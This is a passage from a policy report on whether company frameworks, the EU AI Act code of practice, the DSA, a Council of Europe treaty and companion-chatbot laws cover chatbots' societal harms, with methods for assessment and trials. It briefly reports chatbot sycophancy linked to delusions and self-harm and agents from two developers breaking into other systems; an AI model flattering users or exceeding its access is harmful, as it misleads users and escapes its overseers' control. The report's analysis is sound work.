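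Another reason concerns who should decide what is good for society. In its explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. A model that chose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The October 2026 text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, adds that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. The economist Milton Friedman made a similar argument about companies in 1970, writing that an executive who spends the firm's money on social goals is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it without having been elected.

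Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, most of them at Google, make two more arguments in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (2025). They think that society-wide goals such as civic discourse or public health duplicate human rights, because each comes down to a right that people already have, such as the right to vote or the right to health. They also argue that any single company sees only part of a risk that runs across the whole industry. If one company holds back a system, a competitor may fill the gap. This is hard to deny for cover letters, since applicants would use Gemini if ChatGPT refused to write them.

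#### What the critics can answer

The argument from rights works for only some of these harms. A litigant who waits too long because a court is overwhelmed by chatbot-written filings can invoke her right to a hearing within a reasonable time. But employers have no right to informative cover letters, and programmers have no right to a public archive of other people's answers. Kernohan's conclusion about pollution, that rights are a poor basis for controlling harm that many people cause together, seems to hold here too.

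Allison-Hope and colleagues also recommend that companies judge severity as the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights do, by the number of people affected, the gravity of the harm, and whether it can be remedied. Because this method counts the people affected, it gives weight to a mild harm that reaches a hundred million people, though they don't take it that far. OpenAI would exclude the same harm because it requires that a harm be immediate or one that cannot be remedied.

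What a company can measure depends on what it has tried to measure, so the argument that companies should answer only for measurable effects is weaker than it sounds. No one could test a model's persuasiveness, for example, until researchers built experiments for it. If companies answer only for effects that have been measured, they have an incentive not to look for others. Under NIST's MEASURE 1.1, organisations avoid this problem by recording what they can't measure. OpenAI or Anthropic could publish such a list with very little effort.

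Critics can accept that elected bodies should set social policy and still point out that legislators need facts that developers have and parliaments lack. A developer knows when it changed a model, what the model told people before, and roughly how many people asked it for a cover letter last month. Companies also make some of the decisions they say belong to others. OpenAI concedes that what counts as "helpful and safe" comes out of "inherently value-laden decision-making", and with each default it decides a small question of manners or politics for everyone who doesn't change the setting.

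The case for narrow scope is a good argument against having chatbots try to fix society. A chatbot that refused to help someone apply for a job, for the sake of the labour market, would be insufferable and achieve nothing. But it is a poor argument against monitoring effects on society, which requires no view about how society should be. The fact that each company sees only a fragment even counts in favour of monitoring. If three companies each see a third of the job applications that chatbots write, none of them can judge the total, but a statistics office could add up their published figures, allowing for people who use more than one chatbot.

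Separate documents would also address OpenAI's worry about diluting its thresholds. The company already describes its work as having three parts: the Preparedness Framework for dangerous capabilities, the Model Spec for behaviour, and "AI resilience" for helping society adapt. The societal harms would belong under resilience. OpenAI's March 2026 account of resilience describes aims, but lacks the thresholds, reports and named decision-makers that the Preparedness Framework has for a cyberattack. An assessor who is told that a company handles social effects "elsewhere" should ask for that other document and apply the same five questions to it.

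## Checking what laws and official codes cover

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability. Three months later the European Union published a code of practice that requires companies to assess every advanced model for its ability to manipulate people, and OpenAI signed it. Official rules can therefore restore a check that a company has dropped. It is much less clear whether EU law also covers slower effects, such as essays no longer showing what students have learned. That depends mostly on one sentence in the AI Act.

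### The definition of systemic risk

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI. It bans a few and sets strict rules for others, which it calls high-risk. In education, the high-risk list includes software that schools use to evaluate students' work, but not chatbots that students use to write it.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on, and the strictest apply to models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must test such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

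Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk by three conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) says that these are capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
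3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, for example through the companies that build products on a model.

An effect on "society as a whole" is one of several ways to meet the second condition, but it counts only if it also meets the first condition, about capabilities. Readers who only search the Act for the word "society" will therefore think it covers more than it does.

The Act leaves the method of assessment to the code of practice, particularly its July 2025 Safety and Security chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Under Measure 2.1, a company draws up its list of risks in two ways.

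The company starts with the five broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix adds examples that companies "will draw upon", including risks to public mental health, non-discrimination, economic security and democratic processes, and concentration of power. The company then checks each possible risk against Appendix 1.2, which repeats the three conditions of Article 3(65) as "essential characteristics", and keeps those it judges to be systemic.

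The company must add the four risks in Appendix 1.4 to these risks, regardless of its own assessment: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these four, Measure 4.1 also requires the company to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do. For any other risk, it may choose different criteria if such levels aren't suitable.

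After release, companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for the first report, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
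- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

Each of these is an event with a date, but no such event occurs when a court's backlog grows by a few days every month or a university's degrees slowly lose their meaning.

### What happened to social risks in the drafts

The compulsory list was longer in the first draft, from November 2024, which had six entries. Besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it included AI that automates AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The persuasion entry also covered loss of trust in the media and the homogenisation of knowledge. The latter resembles the finding that people who write with a chatbot produce more similar work.

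*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes how later versions classified risks. The second draft divided them into systemic risks and "additional risks for consideration", and put fundamental rights and public security in the second group. Critics objected that this made serious concerns such as large-scale discrimination optional. The third draft kept the division but softened the label, so companies only had to give the second group "potential consideration". The final text removed that group and moved its risks into the examples in Appendix 1.1.

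Part of this hierarchy survives, because a company must assess manipulation in every case but can consider discrimination, decide that the risk is not systemic and go no further. Torchio and Goodgeri welcome the end of the hierarchy, and they are right that a company can no longer ignore discrimination or mental health altogether.

Manipulation stayed on the compulsory list throughout, but the wording of its entry narrowed. The final version covers "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by someone who targets large populations or important decision-makers. It no longer mentions trust in the media or the homogenisation of knowledge.

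The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) criticizes the Code for mentioning risks to democracy only under manipulation, but the examples in Appendix 1.1 also include democratic processes. Its stronger criticism is that the wording is too abstract to tell a company what to look for. It favors a separate category for "civic discourse and electoral processes", a phrase from another EU law, the Digital Services Act.

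### Three effects, clause by clause

The table follows three effects through the Code, in the order in which a company would apply it.

| Step | Essays that no longer show learning | Sycophancy | Mass political persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.1: is it a candidate? | Yes, as a risk to society, though no example mentions education | Yes, through public mental health | Yes, through democratic processes |
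| Appendix 1.2: is it specific to high-impact capabilities? | Probably not | Disputed | No need to ask, because manipulation is compulsory |
| Appendix 1.4: must the company assess it anyway? | No | No | Yes, if somebody uses the model to manipulate people |
| Measure 4.1: what decides whether the risk is acceptable? | Nothing | Criteria the company chooses, if it counts the risk as systemic | Measurable levels of capability |
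| Measure 9.3: when does it report an incident? | Never | Within 10 or 15 days, if a user dies or comes to serious harm | Not for a change in opinion alone |

The risk to essays falls outside the definition in Appendix 1.2, which requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. GPT-4 fooled the markers at the University of Reading, and anyone can now download a model that writes as well, so writing a passable essay no longer takes one of the most advanced models. The risk arguably met the requirement when GPT-4 was new and few students used it. That changed as cheaper models caught up and the practice spread, at about the time it became a serious problem for universities.

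A company still could not dismiss every effect on degrees this way. The best models can now do original research in mathematics, which free models mostly cannot, so a risk to doctoral theses might qualify for a while. But a law that protected doctorates and left out first-year essays would be strange, and the protection would lapse once free models could do such research too.

Sycophancy has a stronger case for being covered than essays do. Torchio and Goodgeri single out the clause on public mental health because some users' conversations with flattering chatbots have ended in delusions or self-harm. On a strict reading, sycophancy still fails the same test as essays, since the models that flattered users in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues included small ones that anyone can download. Flattery is also a tendency of a model rather than a capability. Even if a company does assess sycophancy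 as a mental health risk, it will look at the effects on users. The assessment would miss the effect on the norm of apologising, because someone who is owed an apology and never gets one is not a mental health case.

Persuasion does not have to pass this test because it is on the compulsory list. It might otherwise fail, because Hackenburg and colleagues made even a small, freely available model persuasive. The developer of such a model probably has no duties under the chapter.

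An accidental political slant is harder to classify. If an update makes a chatbot slightly more favourable to one party, nobody is strategically distorting beliefs or targeting anyone, so the entry on manipulation doesn't obviously apply. The slant would have to qualify as a risk to democratic processes under Appendix 1.1 and then pass the capability test, even though a chatbot needs no special capability to be biased.

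Other parts of the AI Act do little to fill this gap. Article 5 bans some manipulative techniques, but the European Partnership for Democracy points out that applying the ban would require showing significant harm and a direct causal link. The high-risk list includes systems "intended" to influence an election, but general-purpose chatbots are not intended for that.

### The case for a broader reading

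The capability test can reasonably be read as less strict than this. In Appendix 1.1, the Code's drafters tell companies to consider risks such as discrimination, hateful content and intimate images made without consent, all of which fairly weak models can produce. If a risk counted only when weaker models did not pose it, the drafters would have listed risks that could hardly ever qualify. "Specific to" could instead mean that a risk arises from what these models can do, even if others can do it too.

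The Act also gives some weight to a model's reach. Reach matters because a chatbot with a billion users can affect a norm in a way that an equally capable model with a thousand users cannot. Article 3(65) mentions reach, and a recital (an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation) says that systemic risks increase with it. The Commission may consider how many businesses and people use a model when deciding whether to classify it as posing systemic risk.

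The Code's recitals also support this reading. Under the precautionary principle, signatories recognise that they should consider current rates of adoption when they identify risks, especially where there is too little scientific evidence for a full assessment. Under another recital, they should interpret the Code in light of its purpose. On this reading, a company that knows most students use its chatbot should at least consider how that use affects degrees.

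The chairs who led the drafting disagree, at least about the capability test. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they wrote that they had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They urged the Commission to clarify that the duties cover only risks specific to frontier capabilities. They also warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations may soon cover more than the most advanced models, since estimates suggest that hundreds of models will pass it within a few years.

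The broader reading also treats reach differently from the Act and the Code. In the Act, reach helps to show that a risk has a significant impact, the second condition, rather than that it is specific to advanced capabilities, the first. In the Code, reach is only a "contributing" characteristic. A company could accept that a billion users make an effect large and still deny that the effect is specific to advanced capabilities.

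The broader reading seems better for the effects the Code names. The drafters probably wouldn't have listed public mental health if flattery, the best-known threat to it from chatbots, could never count. The narrow reading is probably right for essays, since the text doesn't mention education and the capability is now so common. In either case, the company makes the first judgement, and it has little reason to choose the broader reading.

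Outsiders will also find it hard to check that judgement. When the model goes on sale, the company sends the AI Office a report describing how it identified the risks, but the public may see nothing. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the Code for requiring companies to publish summaries only under limited conditions, and only as far as they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

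The AI Office could widen the list without changing the law. Measure 2.1 requires companies to take account of relevant information from the Office or its scientific panel, so if either sent them a published study of what degrees still show, they would at least have to consider it in their assessments. Article 90 of the Act also lets the panel alert the Office to a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, wording that does not include the test of high-impact capabilities.

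### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. As WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains, it can demand documents, gain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that comes to €600 million.

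The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

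The first known investigations concern security. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, cites a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office judged insufficient. The cases may show how far the Act extends, since lawyers argue that its research exemption covers testing before release.

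A new regulator can reasonably start with break-ins, which have victims and dates. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the requests also covered how companies monitor the use of their models, which is closer to societal harm. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July, the companies that had signed the Code met the AI Office to discuss how information on real-world use could support risk assessments.

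Under Measure 3.5, companies are to gather information after release about a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or effects". Because of the "and/or", a company could arguably comply without monitoring effects at all.

#### Who does the checking

Virkkunen told the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that would use the new powers.

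Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that a total of 71 people work in two units, one for regulation and compliance and the other for the risks of advanced models. The Commission expects about 40 more posts in these units during 2027, for a total of about 110. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Code's chairs wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.

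Senior posts have also taken a long time to fill. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office still had no lead scientific adviser after applications had closed. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

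For societal harms, the expertise of staff may matter as much as their number. A cybersecurity expert can tell whether a company tested its model's hacking ability properly, but judging a company's claim that its chatbot has no effect on degrees takes someone who knows how universities assess students and how to design a survey.

The same announcement describes new transparency duties that may help more with AI-written essays than the clauses on systemic risk do. Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks. In principle, a university could check essays for these marks. However, they are fairly easy to remove, for instance by having another program rephrase the essay, so checking will mostly catch students who don't try to hide their use of AI.

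### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) was written for social networks and search engines, and its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess their systemic risks, including actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse, elections, public health and people's mental well-being.

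These obligations therefore depend on the number of users. A service can't avoid them by arguing that less capable services pose the same risk, and nobody has to show that it meant to influence anyone. A service would clearly have to assess an accidental political slant here, though such a slant is hard to place in the AI Act.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The extra duties don't apply yet, because the designated services have four months, until January 2027, to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the only chatbot named in the decision.

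It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. Many conversations involve no search. The Commission's decision doesn't appear to separate search from ordinary chat, but the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, so the ChatGPT designation could conceivably exclude ordinary chat.

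Article 34 covers risks from a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that these might include the chat function. They add that even a narrow assessment would have to look at how OpenAI designed and trained the model, because this affects the answers that search users get.

The difference matters for the three effects. Asking which party has the better tax plan may well trigger a web search, but asking whether to apologise to a sister probably won't, so coverage of sycophancy in personal advice depends on the argument about related systems. The effect involving essays is poorly covered with or without a search. The DSA protects fundamental rights, including the right to education, but a student isn't deprived of an education when their degree means less to employers.

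The DSA also has stronger evidence requirements. A designated service must repeat its assessment every year, pay for an independent audit and publish the results, and outside researchers can request data. But the first services covered submitted their assessments in August 2023, and the public could not read them until November 2024. On a similar timetable, OpenAI's would appear in 2028.

Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the assessment must also cover media pluralism, including how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. This is one of the few places where a binding rule requires a chatbot company to examine its effect on an institution (journalism) as well as on users.

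Under a recital to the AI Act, when a model is part of a service designated under the DSA, the provider's corresponding AI Act duties should be presumed fulfilled unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. If officials read this generously, they could accept a DSA assessment limited to search in place of a broader one. An assessor should ask OpenAI which effects of ordinary chat it has examined, and under which law.

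### A treaty on democracy and the rule of law

In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. A signature alone doesn't bind a state to carry out a treaty, so finding out whether a state is bound requires checking the list of ratifications.

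Article 5 has two parts, and the second is broader. Under the first, states must seek to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or access to justice. Under the second, they must seek to protect democratic processes, including people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The second part could cover an accidental slant in a popular chatbot. Article 5 might also cover a court overwhelmed by chatbot-written filings if people lose access to justice, although the litigants who sent the filings were not using AI to undermine anything.

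The convention is weaker on the other coverage questions. Its duties fall on states, and the wording "seek to ensure" requires effort rather than a result. Article 16 requires states to have measures for assessing AI's effects on democracy and the rule of law, but it sets no threshold for when an assessment must begin. A state must apply the convention to its own authorities, but for private companies it may either apply the convention's obligations or take other suitable measures.

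The EU intends to implement the convention through the AI Act. Despite the treaty's broad language, a chatbot developer in Europe would therefore still work from the definition in Article 3(65).

### Rules for companion chatbots

California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. That December, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and offer emotional contact. A draft can change before it takes effect, so readers using the third column of this table should check it against the final text.

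| | California | New York | China (December 2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose harm | Users, especially children | Users | Users, the state, and relations between people |
| Trigger | A chatbot that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations | A chatbot that simulates a lasting human relationship | A human-like service; a security assessment at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users |
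| Main duties | Follow a protocol on suicide; disclose that it is AI if users could be misled; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Follow a protocol on suicide; tell users at the start and every three hours that it isn't human | Don't make replacing social contact a design goal; remind users after two hours; have a person take over in emergencies |
| Evidence | From July 2027, yearly counts of referrals to crisis services | No regular public report | Assessments filed with regulators |
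| Who enforces | Users, who can sue | The state's attorney general | Internet regulators |

The two American laws do well on duty and trigger because a company can tell what it has to do, and somebody can take it to court if it doesn't. Both laws respond to deaths, including those of teenagers, and protecting suicidal users is enough to justify them.

The two laws still do very little about friendship or apology as social norms. Neither restricts flattery. A reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human will miss most conversations about a quarrel, because they are over in minutes. Cheng and colleagues also found that disclosure doesn't weaken the effect of flattery. Both laws cover only the user, and not the friend who used to hear about her troubles.

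California's yearly counts will also be hard to interpret. If a company refers twice as many users to crisis services as it did the year before, its users may be in greater distress, but it may also have more users or a better way of spotting those at risk. The counts would be more useful if the law also required companies to report how many users they have and estimate how many cases they missed.

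Whether these laws cover ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini depends on each law's definitions. California's law covers chatbots that are capable of meeting a user's social needs, which probably includes a general-purpose chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. New York's covers systems that simulate a relationship, so the maker of a general-purpose chatbot has more room to argue that its product does something else.

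China's draft is the only one of the three that specifically mentions harm to relationships between people. It would forbid services that damage these relationships and prohibit companies from designing chatbots to replace human contact. Like the DSA, it ties its assessment to the number of users, but its threshold is far lower.

The draft's ban on damaging social relationships is so broad and vague that a company can't know in advance what would break it. The same draft forbids content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, and a government that censors political speech could use such clauses against a chatbot that helps people organise. The rule on design goals, by contrast, is easy to evade, because a company can nearly always say that it never aimed to replace human contact. A more useful rule would require large services to measure whether heavy users see less of their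 friends and to publish the result, and would give officials much less power over what a chatbot may say.

### Bills in the US Congress

The United States had no comparable federal law at the start of December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill on 24 September. It would set up a permanent safety board in the same department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

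Like the companies' safety frameworks, these bills mainly address whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. That approach suits cyberattacks and weapons, but it deals poorly with the loss of value of covering letters, because no single model is responsible for that loss and blocking the next one would not reverse it.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to protecting people who don't use chatbots, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company could presumably use that rule if an AI agent broke into its systems. The rule would not help a job applicant whose honest letter has lost its value, because no model has acted against him.

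None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep their rules on companion chatbots if Congress passed one of them. A state could also require companies to publish figures on the wider effects of chatbots, which none of the proposals would require nationally.

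## Assessing a chatbot before release and tracking it afterwards

A law requiring companies to publish figures on the wider effects of chatbots would achieve little unless somebody knew how to produce them. Timing makes those figures hard to produce. Before release, a developer can still change almost anything about a chatbot, but it has not yet affected any courts or schools. By the time its effects are visible, people have arranged their work around the chatbot and changing it is expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980, and no method fully resolves it. An assessor can at least record her predictions early and check them later.

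### Does it need to be a chatbot?

Wang and colleagues suggest asking, before building a chatbot, whether a narrow system with well-defined abilities would solve the problem with less disruption. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that the industry should stop treating the chatbot as the default form of AI.

Their argument starts with the interface. A search engine lists sources that the user has to compare, and a spreadsheet shows its formulas, but a chatbot usually gives one fluent answer, and the user can't easily tell what it left out. People also treat the chatbot as they would a person in conversation, and trust it, even when they know it is a machine. They check its answers less, gradually get worse at checking, and so rely on it more. Employers then come to expect everyone to use chatbots, investors fund them, and alternatives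 become harder to find.

The alternatives Ghosh and colleagues suggest include sliders, simulations and tools that perform one defined step and show their inputs. Google's NotebookLM is a partial example, since it works from documents the user uploads and cites them. A chatbot could also offer several answers to a question of opinion, which might help keep people's writing from becoming more alike. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which models from several families, asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of two answers.

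Ghosh and colleagues concede that conversation helps language learners, people with certain disabilities and people who struggle with ordinary software, and say they object only to making it the sole interface. This is a large concession, because someone representing herself in court, for example, may not know which form she needs, and a tool that requires her to know won't help her. Many of their other complaints, such as data centres' water use and the low pay of data workers, apply to large AI models with or without a chat interface.

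A narrow tool can also cause societal harm. The AI tool on the freelance platform only wrote cover letters, but it still made cover letters less useful to employers. A narrow purpose does protect against other harms, such as flattery in personal advice, because people don't use a cover-letter tool for personal advice.

It therefore makes more sense to ask the question about each use than about AI as a whole. A public office that receives too many badly completed forms could compare a chatbot with a clearer form. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a check of this kind, in which the assessor asks whether an organisation considered simpler alternatives without AI and has evidence that its system outperforms them. This is a good test for an organisation buying a chatbot, but it is much less useful to OpenAI when it decides whether to release the next version of ChatGPT,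 because there is no single task on which to compare a general-purpose product with the alternatives.

### Predicting the effects

The next step is a social impact assessment. Wang and colleagues point out that other fields have established processes for assessing effects on health, the environment and human rights. Each requires someone to identify and predict a project's effects, monitor what happens and respond.

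Since 1970 the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to describe the effects of major projects and compare them with the alternatives, including doing nothing. For most of the period from 1978 to 2025, federal regulations also required them to consider cumulative effects, meaning a project's effects added to those of everything else affecting the same river or forest. AI assessments need the same rule. Otherwise each developer can truthfully report that its chatbot makes little difference to the value of an essay, given all the other chatbots.

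The Act also lets an agency that predicts serious damage publish the prediction and go ahead, which is a well-known weakness. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that the Act prohibits "uninformed" rather than "unwise" decisions.

Human-rights assessments start from the people affected. Allison-Hope and colleagues recommend them as a model and add that companies should assess risks continuously rather than once. They also found that some of the most helpful analyses of the first risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act considered all the companies together. That approach seems right for chatbots too, because a university has to deal with all of them at once.

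An assessment is most useful if its predictions could turn out to be wrong. A university introducing a study assistant could write, using invented numbers for illustration: "The correlation between coursework marks and supervised exam marks is now 0.6. We expect it to stay above 0.5 for two years, and if it doesn't, we will move half of the coursework marks to supervised tests." Anyone could check that prediction later, whereas "The assistant may affect academic integrity" is almost impossible to disprove. The university should make the same prediction separately for students working in a second language, because an assessment scores lower on the assurance checklist if it ignores how effects are distributed or how they change over time.

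Talking to the people affected should improve the predictions. Wang and colleagues think that focus groups with teachers could have helped OpenAI prepare for ChatGPT's launch. They also suggest that OpenAI could have launched it with watermarks, a detection tool, confidence scores on answers and a paid version that protected users' data. The detector OpenAI released was too unreliable to use, so having it two months earlier would probably have changed little. A version that protected data might have prevented Samsung's leak. Universities might have benefited more from a few months' warning than from any of these features, because they could have rewritten their assessment rules before term began.

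### Three layers of tests

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sort tests into three layers by how much context they include. Capability tests examine the model and its parts, human interaction tests examine its effects on users, and systemic impact tests examine its effects on society, the economy and the environment. For false information, a tester might count a model's errors, check whether readers believe them, and study whether people's trust in shared sources of news has changed. Testers can work on all three layers at the same time.

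Applied to a chatbot that students use, the layers look like this:

| Layer | A possible test | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Have the chatbot answer old exam questions and mix its answers in with students' work for marking | Whether students would hand such answers in |
| Human interaction | Give a random half of the students access, then test everyone without AI | What a degree is worth once everybody has access |
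| Systemic impact | Compare coursework marks with supervised results over several years, and ask employers how far they rely on degrees | Whether chatbots caused the change, unless there is a comparison group |

Weidinger and colleagues found that tests in the second and third layers were rare. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), much of the same team then searched for evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. They found more than 200, most of which examined only the model. The evaluations concentrated on a few questions and barely covered others. Ninety-five concerned stereotypes and toxic content, and 23% of those measured associations between gender and occupation.

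The newest large count, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), doesn't update this figure because it left out effects on society, such as inequality and loss of trust, on the grounds that these depend on how people use a model. It examined 186 reports that developers had published alongside their models and 248 later sources, and covered seven topics closer to the model itself, including bias, privacy and energy use. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) still relies on a 2023 review for the claim that systemic effects get too little testing. Testing at the third layer is probably still limited, but there seems to be no current figure.

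Even on the seven easier topics, developers reported little. Their reports averaged 0.77 for detail on a scale from 0 to 3, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. This probably exaggerates the difference, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for these topics but scored developers' reports even if they didn't mention the topics. Developers have also reported less about bias and energy use over time, which this difference in method does not easily explain. In one of ten interviews, a developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

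Newer tests are more ambitious but still concern individuals. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. Another model judged the 48,540 conversations against 809 criteria, with six conversations for each criterion and model. The tested models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for helpful conduct, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harm. In 83.3% of the cases that human experts checked, a majority of the experts agreed with the judging model.

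Testing a chatbot with simulated users improves on scoring single answers for toxicity, since a chatbot may encourage dependence only after several turns. But simulation can't show effects on people's lives, such as a teenager neglecting friends or an employer doubting a graduate's degree. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human AI Systems* reports that only about 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2023 involved human data, so most AI researchers have little practice studying people.

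Google DeepMind (2023) proposed that model developers do most of the capability testing, application makers do most of the testing with users, and third parties do most of the work on systemic impact. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build both the model and the application, so both kinds of testing fall to them. Universities and statistics offices know more than an AI company about schools and labour markets, but they can't assess systemic impact without information that the companies hold.

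### Releasing in stages

Wang and colleagues want developers to release a chatbot first to groups that it is likely to affect heavily and study how people use it in their own settings, much as drug companies try a new medicine on small groups before selling it to everyone. OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 is a partial precedent. OpenAI released four versions of increasing size between February and November while outside groups studied the risks, but it staged the release by model size rather than by who could use it.

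*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) recommends real-world trials with gradual release to study effects on mental health. It describes the assessment of effects on society as "greatly under-emphasized in current research". More than 100 people contributed to it, including staff of several leading developers.

Staged release has several problems, some of which Wang and colleagues admit. The company decides which communities take part and on what terms. Some marginalised communities are more optimistic about technology than others, which may affect how they judge its risks. A community might also hesitate to complain if it fears losing early access.

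Competition also makes staged release less useful. A staged release of ChatGPT in 2022 could have given a few universities time to find out how it affected their students' essays. In 2026 a student left out of the first stage can use a rival chatbot that writes just as well. Staging probably still works for abilities that no widely available chatbot has, but people can no longer learn much from it about ordinary essay writing.

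#### How many people a trial needs

A staged release also allows a proper experiment, if the developer chooses at random who gets the new version first. Suppose that half of all people apologise after a quarrel, and the developer wants to know whether a new version shifts that share by two percentage points. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size if there is one. The number of people needed in each group is

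*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With shares of 50% and 48%, this gives

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.2500 + 0.2496) / 0.0004 ≈ 9,800

The trial therefore needs about 19,600 people in all. Detecting a shift of one point would take four times as many, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. A trial with 400 people in each group, about the size of each experiment on flattery by Cheng and colleagues, can reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more.

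If a billion users each had one quarrel a year, a drop of just two percentage points in how often they apologize would mean 20 million fewer apologies a year. A company with that many users could easily recruit 20,000 of them for a study, but most university researchers could not afford to.

The developer would need the same sample size for any group it wants to study separately. To detect a two-point shift among teenagers alone, it would need about 9,800 teenagers with the new version and 9,800 without.

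#### When one person's result depends on everyone else's

The formula assumes that giving one person a chatbot doesn't affect anybody else in the trial. This is false for essays, because an essay's value depends on what other students hand in.

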